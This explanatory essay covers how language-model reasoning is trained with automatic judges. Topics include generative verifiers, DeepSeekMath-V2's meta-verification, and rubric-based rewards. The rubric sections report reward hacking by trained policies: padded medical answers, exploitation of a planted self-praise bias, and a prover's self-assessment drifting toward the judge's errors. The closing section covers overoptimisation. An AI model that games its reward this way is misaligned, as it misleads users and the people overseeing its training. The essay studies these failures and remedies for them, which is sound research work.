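In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang and colleagues turned judging into ordinary text generation. The model reads the question x and the answer y, writes an analysis v, and then answers whether y is correct. The score is the probability it gives to the word "Yes". Two analyses of the same answer can differ, so a developer can sample K of them and average:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σ_k P("Yes" | x, y, v_k)

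The judge can therefore spend more computation on a hard answer by writing a longer analysis, or by writing several and averaging their scores. But if three analyses give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, even though the third may be the only one that identifies a real mistake.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers first trained reasoning judges to imitate example analyses, and then to prefer better analyses to worse ones. In 2025, developers moved to reinforcement learning for models such as RM-R1. The judge reasons, gives a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches a known label. This is RLVR with the verdict as the checkable answer, so somebody still has to supply the labels.

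Many of these judges end with a yes or no. A policy can learn little from that, because a proof with one repairable gap scores the same as nonsense. *OmniVerifier-C1* (October 2026) makes this criticism and trains a judge to give graded scores instead.

### A judge trained on expert scores

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the idea to proofs in ordinary prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote and revised proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them:

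| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Complete and rigorous, with every step justified |
| 0.5 | Sound overall, with minor errors or missing details |
| 0 | A fatal error or a critical gap |

The judge receives the problem, the proof and these criteria, but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and then gives a score s′. If the experts gave the proof s, the judge's reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

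A judge that scores a worthless proof 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that scores it 1 gets 0. The formula favours a definite score over a hedged one. Suppose that, on the judge's evidence, a proof has a 70% chance of being perfect and a 30% chance of being worthless. A score of 1 gets an average reward of 0.7, while a score of 0.5 gets 0.5. So the judge's score isn't the probability that the proof is correct.

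A judge of unsolved problems has no reference solution to work from, but this may reduce its accuracy less than the study with planted mistakes suggested. When *QED-Nano* (2026) compared graders for training a small prover, adding a reference proof to the marking scheme slightly reduced agreement with Gemini 3 Pro's grades. However, the test did not measure agreement with experts' grades.

### The right score for an invented reason

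Suppose a proof has a false step on page 11, and the experts score it 0. A judge that objects to a correct step on page 4 and gives the proof 0 still earns the full reward, because R_score does not depend on the analysis. Anyone who used this review to revise the proof would rewrite page 4 and leave the mistake on page 11.

Shao and colleagues answer this with *meta-verification*. A second judge reads the problem, the proof and the first judge's analysis. It then scores the analysis from 0 to 1, according to whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses to train it. The first judge's reward becomes

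R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta

where R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, the invented fault on page 4 should now earn little or nothing, even with the right score.

The average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, and its proof scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier rated these analyses, and training had rewarded the judge for getting high ratings from it, so part of the gain may come from fitting the meta-verifier's errors.

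A later study, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives more independent support. Experts reviewed 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems and described the errors they found. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its analysis matched the experts' for only 55.1% of them. It rejected many of the others for a wrong or incomplete reason.

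Kong and colleagues also trained a judge with 35 billion parameters, adding one ingredient at a time. They tested it on 94 proofs it hadn't seen:

| Training or method, cumulative | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the analysis too | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
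| More expert labels on hard proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs as correct examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| Eight passes that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Rewarding the analysis also improved the verdict, but only by a few points. Balancing correct and incorrect proofs in the training data helped more. Most of the hard proofs that experts labeled were wrong, so the judge had learned to reject too often. The researchers had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added the repaired versions as correct examples. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same 94 proofs, so a smaller model trained for the job can beat a stronger general one. That advantage may be smaller on new problems, since the training data could include other proofs of the test problems.

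### Rewarding an honest admission

DeepSeek next used its judge as the reward model for a prover, the policy that writes proofs. When the prover had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The prover writes a proof Y, followed by an analysis Z that ends with its own score s′. The judge's score s for the proof is R_Y, and the analysis earns

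R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta(Z)

If the response follows the required layout, the total reward is

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z

With a perfect analysis score, R_meta(Z) = 1, the possible rewards include these:

| Proof and self-assessment | R_Y | R_Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed proof, claimed to be perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failed proof, honestly admitted | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Half-right proof, claimed to be perfect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
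| Half-right proof, honestly admitted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Correct proof, scored 0 by the prover | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Correct proof, recognised as correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

For any given proof, the prover gets a higher reward for an accurate self-assessment than for an inaccurate one. But a worse proof never gets a higher reward than a better one, however accurate the self-assessment, so the prover can't gain by writing bad proofs and rating them as bad. Its best strategy is to find and fix the faults before it submits.

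"Failed" and "correct" in the table refer to the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge misses the false step on page 11 and gives the proof 1. A prover that notices the mistake and scores itself 0 earns 0.76, while a prover that scores itself 1 earns 1. In this case the formula gives the honest answer a lower reward, which trains the prover to share the judge's mistake.

### Labels without experts

As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, and the judge needs new labeled examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling in three steps:

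1. The judge writes n separate analyses of a new proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives m opinions. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the fault.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score. If no reported fault survives, the proof receives 1. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

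The method relies on false steps being hard to find but easier to confirm once somebody has pointed to them, as with security flaws in software. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding the false step on page 11, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 32 independent analyses will find it.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but give no figure. The weak point is the rule for a score of 1, which treats the lack of a confirmed objection as evidence of correctness. If the judge cannot notice a certain kind of fault, proofs with that fault get the top score, and the next version of the judge learns from those scores.

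### Contest results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revises the best proofs to address the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 analyses.

The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it solved 11 of 12 problems completely and scored 118 out of 120. The best human score was 90. It also solved four of six problems at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth.

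Mathematicians graded these contest proofs, along with the system's proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind. DeepSeek's own judge graded the rest, including a comparison on 91 in-house problems where DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison is weak evidence, because only DeepSeek's prover was trained to score well with that judge.

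The expert-graded results are much better evidence that the judge works. The judge's scores determined which proofs to revise and which to submit, and the proofs that solved a problem completely had passed all 64 checks. On the unsolved problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. The 2024 contests were public when DeepSeek trained the model, so it may have seen some solutions, but this is less of a concern for the 2025 olympiad.

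Other systems have since overtaken DeepSeekMath-V2. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a January 2026 version of Google's Deep Think solved problem 6 of the 2025 olympiad, which DeepSeekMath-V2 had missed. The problem had been public for six months by then. Aletheia, a research system that Google built on Deep Think, scored 95% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench in February. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving most of the research problems in First Proof's third round.

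### Learning to solve by learning to judge

DeepSeek used one model as both prover and judge, and started each round of prover training from the newly trained judge. Chen and colleagues tested how learning to solve problems and learning to judge solutions contribute to each other. They trained small Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to decide whether their own solutions were right. In both cases, they got the labels by comparing final answers with an answer key.

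| Model size | Average accuracy, trained to solve | Average accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per answer, solve | Tokens per answer, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only on judging solved problems about as well as models trained on solving, and their answers were much shorter. But training on solving lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging another model's answers from 59.8% to 55.2%, while training on judging raised it to 65.7%. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the largest model's average accuracy at solving to 40.3%.

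Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to judge detects errors in its own reasoning sooner, so it uses fewer words on needless checking. In a separate test, they gave models a partial solution with planted mistakes, and the model trained to judge recovered more often than the others.

The result needs some caution, because models from this family have improved on older mathematics tests even when trained with random rewards. On the newest of the six tests, AIME 2025, the largest model scored 11.7% after training on judging and 18.1% after training on solving. The gains from either kind of training were also sometimes small. With a majority vote over its answers, the smallest model scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on judging.

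The method also needs an answer key and discards every question that the model always gets wrong, so it has the same limits as RLVR on proofs and very hard problems.

### One objection is enough

Suppose a judge has only a 20% chance of finding a subtle flaw in a single reading of a proof. If it reads the proof nine times independently, a majority of the readings will find the flaw about 2% of the time, so majority voting makes the judge worse. But at least one reading will find it 87% of the time. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rejects a proof as soon as any check reports an error. In the paper's experiments, majority voting hardly changed a judge's performance, while this stricter rule kept improving it as more checks were added.

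The best version also changes what each check examines. The first check covers the whole proof, the next two each focus on one half, and the next four each focus on one quarter. Checking stops when an error turns up, so a bad proof may need only one check. On 1,000 olympiad-level proofs, this raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

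Some of those lost "correct" proofs were wrong. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that human graders had marked correct. In ten, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. Six objections were minor, and four were nonsense. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of the 20 objections were nonsense. The strict rule works only if the judge rarely invents faults, which is also the goal of meta-verification.

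The requirement gets stricter as the number of checks grows. If a judge wrongly objects to a correct proof 1% of the time, independently at each check, the proof will pass all nine checks 91% of the time, but all 64 only 53% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also used the method to guide revisions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 out of 42 on the 2025 olympiad when it answered directly, 17 when it revised its proofs until 12 whole-proof checks found no errors, and 22 when it revised them using the version that examines smaller and smaller parts of a proof. That version used about eight times as many tokens as answering directly. The model scored zero on two of the six problems with all three approaches, and with so few problems, some of the difference could be luck.

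### Faults that every check misses

These calculations assume that checks are independent, but Kong and colleagues' results show that they are far from it. Before the final step in their table, a single pass accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of flawed ones. If eight passes were independent, all eight would accept only about 19% of valid proofs and almost no flawed ones. Instead, they accepted 79.4% and 15.0%. Because the passes mostly gave the same verdicts, requiring all eight to accept a proof rejected few additional valid proofs, but it also let through most of the flawed proofs that a single pass would accept.

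If each check has a chance q of finding a fault, n independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 2%, 64 checks still miss the fault 27% of the time. When q is 0, more checks don't help. If only one proof in 100 is right, and the judge cannot detect the fault in 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the proofs that pass unlimited checking are wrong.

A prover and judge built from the same model are especially likely to share such faults, because a misconception that leads to a false step can also make the step look right. But a model can also miss kinds of errors as a judge that it rarely makes as a prover. GPT-5.5 made few errors of reasoning or structure in its own university-level proofs, yet those two kinds accounted for 88% of the flawed proofs it wrongly accepted as a judge.

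Using judges from different companies may not be enough either. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) gave 200 proofs to three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked each to mark every step as correct or incorrect. On 26 of the proofs, every model mislabeled at least one step. If their errors had been independent, we would expect less than one such proof.

The number overstates the problem, because some of the disagreement is about conventions. The benchmark marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, even if that step is true. One of the paper's examples also has a doubtful label. The proof needs many pairs of numbers whose product is a perfect square, and it finds them by repeatedly removing two numbers that match in a certain way. The benchmark marks this step as unjustified, but the argument looks sound. The error seems to come one step later, where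 the proof counts pairs by the square roots of their products, even though two pairs can share a product, as 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 do. Two of the four models marked that later step as the first error.

LeanPRM is mainly meant to give a judge training labels that don't come from another judge. Claude writes each step of a proof in ordinary prose and in Lean, without feedback on whether the Lean code works. Lean then finds the first step that fails. A second model call filters out failures that come only from the Lean code, and the judge trains on the prose alone.

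With this training, a judge of four billion parameters labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of the 200 proofs, up from 48.2%. The same model reached 60.3% after training on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. But the labels are noisy. Claude Opus 5 audited 30 steps labeled with each of the two most common kinds of mathematical error, and found 13 sound in each group. Most of these were mislabeled because the Lean version had failed for a technical reason. The practical gain was small. When the judge chose among 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

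### Judging research proofs

Google DeepMind's Aletheia uses a prose judge on research mathematics. One part generates a solution, a second, the judge, looks for flaws, and a third revises, until the judge approves or the system runs out of attempts. Each part makes several calls to a Gemini model. Feng and colleagues found that a model notices more of its own mistakes when it checks the final text separately from the reasoning that produced it. They suggest that training may reward bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. *QED* (2026), an open-source system for proving open problems, also separates the prover from the judge, because they produced circular reasoning when they shared a context.

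Aletheia can also return no solution. On one internal set of doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and just over 82% of those answers were correct. Its judge was therefore useful, but roughly one in six of the answers it approved was wrong. On olympiad problems, 96% of the solutions it returned were correct.

The first round of First Proof was a harder test. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports how two versions of the system did on the ten problems. Both returned solutions to the same six and nothing for the other four. Experts accepted at least one solution to each of the six, though they were divided on one. Of the 12 solutions that had passed Aletheia's judge and a further automatic review, experts accepted nine.

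The three solutions failed for different reasons. In one, the system read an ambiguous term in an outdated sense. InfoQ (2026) quotes Google's researchers as saying that Aletheia tends to misread ambiguous questions. In another, the system applied a rule about manifolds without checking the condition that makes it valid. The automatic review had marked this solution as fixable, and the system had revised it, but the fatal error remained. The third left out too much detail.

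The experts disagreed about another solution to the same problem as the third. Five of seven rated it correct and two thought it incomplete, though none found an error. They agreed on the mathematics and on which steps were sketchy, but not on whether the proof was publishable after minor revisions. A judge trained to predict an expert's score can't settle that disagreement, because the score it learns to predict depends on which expert supplied the label.

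Competition mathematics mostly avoids this because its proofs use a limited set of standard theorems and graders have marking schemes. Under DeepSeek's criteria, a proof cannot get full marks if it cites a result without proving it. That rule is workable in an olympiad but not in a research paper that builds on decades of other work. A judge can also be too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid university-level proofs, 94 of them because it treated things such as conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as real errors.

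When a proof is disputed, one can ask for more detail until the doubt disappears, and if necessary formalize the proof in Lean. *Turing Agent* (2026) did this for three results in theoretical computer science from OpenAI's October release. A treatment plan has no such final check, and a judge would first have to identify which considerations a good plan must address.

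## How can answers be graded when there is nothing to check them against?

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that an answer to a particular question should meet. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers now use them to train models on questions in medicine, law and science that have no single right answer. A judge may be able to check whether a treatment plan specifies when to restart a blood thinner, even if it can't tell how good the plan is overall.

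### Scoring with a rubric

Here is a possible rubric for the patient with the bleeding ulcer:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says when to restart the blood thinner | 5 |
| Compares the risk of a stroke with the risk of another bleed | 3 |
| Checks the patient's kidney function | 2 |
| Recommends ibuprofen for pain, which can make ulcers bleed | −4 |

A language model reads the question, the answer and the rubric, and decides whether each criterion applies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then calculate the reward as

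R = (weights of good criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights)

ignoring the minus signs. Suppose a plan says when to restart the drug, checks kidney function and doesn't recommend ibuprofen, but never compares the two risks. Its reward is (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or about 0.79.

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, uses a slightly different formula. It adds up the weights of all the criteria that apply, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

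| Answer | First formula | HealthBench formula |
|---|---|---|
| The plan above | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| The same plan, but with ibuprofen | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A blank page | 0.29 | 0 |

Multiplying the first score by 14, subtracting 4 and dividing by 10 gives the second, so both formulas rank the answers to a question in the same order. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so it calculates the same advantages from either formula.

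### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. That takes a lot of expert time, so *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write criteria for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For each question, a model read a reference answer and listed 7 to 20 criteria. It labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

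They then trained a small Qwen model with GRPO. For comparison, they also tried simpler rewards in which a judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. In one experiment, they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other HealthBench conversations:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
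| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added about 8 points to the simplest method, and so did giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. A rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Models that saw a reference answer wrote rubrics about as useful as those written by people. Having models write the rubrics makes the method much cheaper, but somebody still has to supply the reference answers.

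HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so it suits a model trained on rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rubrics improved on the simplest method by at most 7% in relative terms.

In the version that scored best, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall score instead of using the weighted formula. This avoids choosing exact weights, but makes it harder to see why an answer got its score. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise.

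Developers have since tried rubric rewards in other fields. Scale AI, the data company behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, reports that a model with four billion parameters, trained with rubrics on legal analysis, beat the much larger GPT-4.1. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can also help when the final answer can be checked, by penalising unsound reasoning such as miracle steps.

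### When the judge misreads the rubric

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, reported what happens when a model trains on rubric scores for a long time. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B).

Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but were not used in training. On answers from the original model, the weak judge agreed with their majority verdict on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

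Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that it now marked them as met but hadn't at the previous check. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel judges rejected it:

| Training judge | Wrong credits, medicine | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

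Late in medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credits were therefore wrong. Some of these are probably mistakes the judge would make on any answer, so the rise is better evidence of reward hacking than the level. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise under the same conditions, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

HealthBench served as an outside check on the medical runs. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7% even though its training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

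Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a restart date and a reason, but the plan gives only the date |
| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The plan arranges a follow-up visit, and the judge assumes this includes a blood test |
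| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The criterion requires a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers, but the plan mentions only "stomach tests" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. A better judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

Judges can also have biases unrelated to the rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such biases so they would know when a model began to exploit them. In one experiment, answers containing self-praise got a bonus of 0.5. A small Qwen model trained with this bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

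The models exploited the planted preference in six of the eight experiments. They tended to find it sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers. One likely reason is that training for quality then makes the feature more common too.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. In the ulcer example, a plan gets 5 points for naming a restart date, even if that date is dangerously early.

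To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
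|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were almost three times as long. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding something. A model can do well on such a rubric by mentioning as much as possible, but each extra claim adds to the risk of error. This is a plausible explanation, though the researchers didn't test it by training on more balanced rubrics.

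The judges without a rubric were still told to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This probably made them harsher on long answers. No doctors compared the two models. On HealthBench's conversations, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Still, a drop in factual correctness is worrying in a medical model, regardless of how length is judged.

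Replacing the weak judge with a stronger one during training reduced the drop in overall quality from about 2.3 points to about 1.0 in medicine, and from about 1.7 to about 0.3 in science. But even a perfect judge can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover, so the rubric has to improve as well.

### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Using the best available judge for every answer in training is expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a stronger judge that cost at least 20 times as much as their training judge. They kept the cheaper judge and randomly ignored some of the criteria at each training step. Ignoring 30–50% of them worked best. The judge grades all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a neat summary to seem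 well organised, therefore earns a reward only some of the time.

Suppose training ignores each criterion with probability f. An answer's lead over its group then shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − f, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels. But the lead also becomes noisier, with a variance of

f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and δ_k is the answer's result on that criterion minus the group's average. With f = 50%, an answer that leads by 5 points on a single criterion has a variance of 6.25. An answer that leads by 1 point on each of five criteria has a variance of only 1.25. Dropout therefore gives a less reliable reward to answers that depend on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

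They tested the method on medical and scientific questions that differed from the training data, using the stronger judge. These are the results for a Qwen model with eight billion parameters:

| Criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late in training | Science, peak | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
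| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, stopping at the peak without dropout would have given 67.5, about ten points higher than the late-training score with dropout. Knowing when to stop therefore matters more than dropout, but the cheap judge's scores can't show when to stop because they keep rising after the peak.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers when given the rubric, then measure how much less probable the same answers are without it. The gap should shrink as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's scores. Before training, the medical model scored 0.75 when given the rubric, about twice the best score after training with the weak judge (0.38).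 Much of a rubric score may therefore depend on whether the model picks the right points to mention.

Dropout works less well when criteria are similar. If the rubric contains the same criterion twice, ignoring criteria at random with f = 50% removes both copies only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and ignoring them together removes both 50% of the time, and this improved the results further. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, did worse than using the rubric unchanged.

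The stronger judge in this study also used rubrics, so the gains don't show that dropout helps with faults the rubrics omit. The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) describes other remedies. Developers can add criteria to penalize each recurring fault they notice, which is laborious, or have a model rewrite the rubric during training, which takes more resources and may make training less stable. They can also score any unsafe answer 0, in which case the plan with ibuprofen would get 0 instead of 0.50.

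A rubric can also be built from a model's own mistakes. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, gave a language model wrong solutions along with the correct answers and had it list the errors that caused them, about 250 in each subject. A judge then rejected any new solution that contained one of these errors. Training with these verdicts as the reward worked nearly as well as training with verified answers, and needed as little as 20% of the labeled answers. However, the problems were technical ones, such as mathematics and coding, where one can find out which solutions are wrong. For treatment plans, experts would first have to identify the bad ones.

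### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a known answer

If a good reference answer exists, a developer can do without both the rubric and the judge. The policy writes some reasoning z, and the reward depends on how probable this reasoning makes the reference answer y*. A 2025 method called RLPR averages the probabilities of the answer's T tokens, as Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *DARL*:

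r = (1/T) Σ_i π(y*_i | x, z, y*_<i)

Nobody has to write a program that can tell whether two long answers mean the same thing. But a plain average can penalise useful reasoning. Suppose the reference answer has ten tokens, and the only difficult one is the number of days to wait before restarting the drug. Without reasoning, the model gives this token a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.99. Some useful reasoning raises the difficult token to 0.6 but lowers the others to 0.93:

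| How the reward combines the tokens | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (RLPR) | 0.901 | 0.897 |
| Geometric mean | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Average weighted toward difficult tokens | 0.13 | 0.61 |

With the plain average, the useful reasoning scores slightly below no reasoning at all, so training could teach the model to stop reasoning. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Native Reasoning Models* that models trained with RLPR's reward did begin to write short, repetitive reasoning. Their method, Native Reasoning Training, uses a geometric mean or a weighted average instead. In the weighted version shown here, each token's weight is proportional to the negative log of its probability without reasoning.

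Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.2 on nine tests after training with the weighted reward on 200,000 ordinary questions and answers, without any worked reasoning. It averaged 50.8 with RLPR and 46.0 with ordinary training on the answers.

These methods still favour the exact wording of the reference answer. DARL is meant to correct this by adding a bonus when the model's own answer is less probable than the reference, as long as the difference stays within a limit. It beat RLPR by an average of 1.3 points on six reasoning tests and 9.5 points on seven others. The gain on writing was only about 3.4 points, although one might expect varied answers to matter most there.

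DARL relies on the assumption that reasoning which makes the reference answer probable will also lead to other good answers, and it doesn't check whether the model's own answer is right. The assumption is reasonable when the two answers are different wordings of the same fact, but less so when they are different treatment plans.

All three methods depend on the quality of the reference answer. If the reference plan restarts the drug too early, training rewards reasoning that leads to the same mistake. The reward also measures only whether the reference answer becomes more probable after the reasoning, not whether the reasoning supports it. Open research questions have no reference answer. Most tests of these methods used questions with checkable answers, so they are weak evidence about open-ended work.

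### Grading real work by hand

People who know a job well can also grade the work. The research group Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and held models to the same standards as human workers (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

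Epoch published another round in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of benchmark results. Hong and colleagues say one reason for such a gap is that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade.

Grading real work takes more effort than running most benchmarks, so it suits occasional tests of finished models better than training, which needs a score for every attempt.

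## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect judge?

Training requires a score for every attempt, so developers use automatic judges, which make mistakes. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. Random mistakes do limited harm. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards for 20% of a policy's groups of answers, the policy lost little accuracy. But in another experiment, described below, policies learned to exploit a judge that was right about 98% of the time on ordinary answers.

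Random errors don't reward any behaviour consistently, but many of the errors real judges make do. Suppose a judge's only mistake is accepting every wrong answer that contains a certain meaningless phrase. If the policy writes the phrase in one wrong answer per 1,000 attempts, the judge is 99.9% accurate.

A phrase that fools the judge works on every question, whereas a right answer helps with only one. As training makes the phrase more common, the judge misgrades a larger share of the answers. If the policy ends up writing the phrase every time, a judge that was 99.9% accurate before training will be wrong on every answer.

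### Overoptimisation

Plotting how real quality changes as a policy trains would require people to grade a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large reward model, called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's choices. Then they optimised a policy against a proxy and graded the policy's answers with the gold model.

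At first both scores rose. With more optimisation, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from the original one, using the KL divergence:

KL = average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), over answers y from the new policy

If training restricted a policy to a tenth of its original answers, by probability, the KL divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-N, one can calculate it without looking at any answers:

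KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With N = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6. To derive the formula, let u be the share of possible answers that a given answer outscores. If there are no ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 before selection, and the best of N answers has the density N·u^(N−1). Averaging the log of this density over the selected answers gives the formula.

With d = √KL, the gain in the gold score followed two simple curves:

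best-of-N: d(α − βd)

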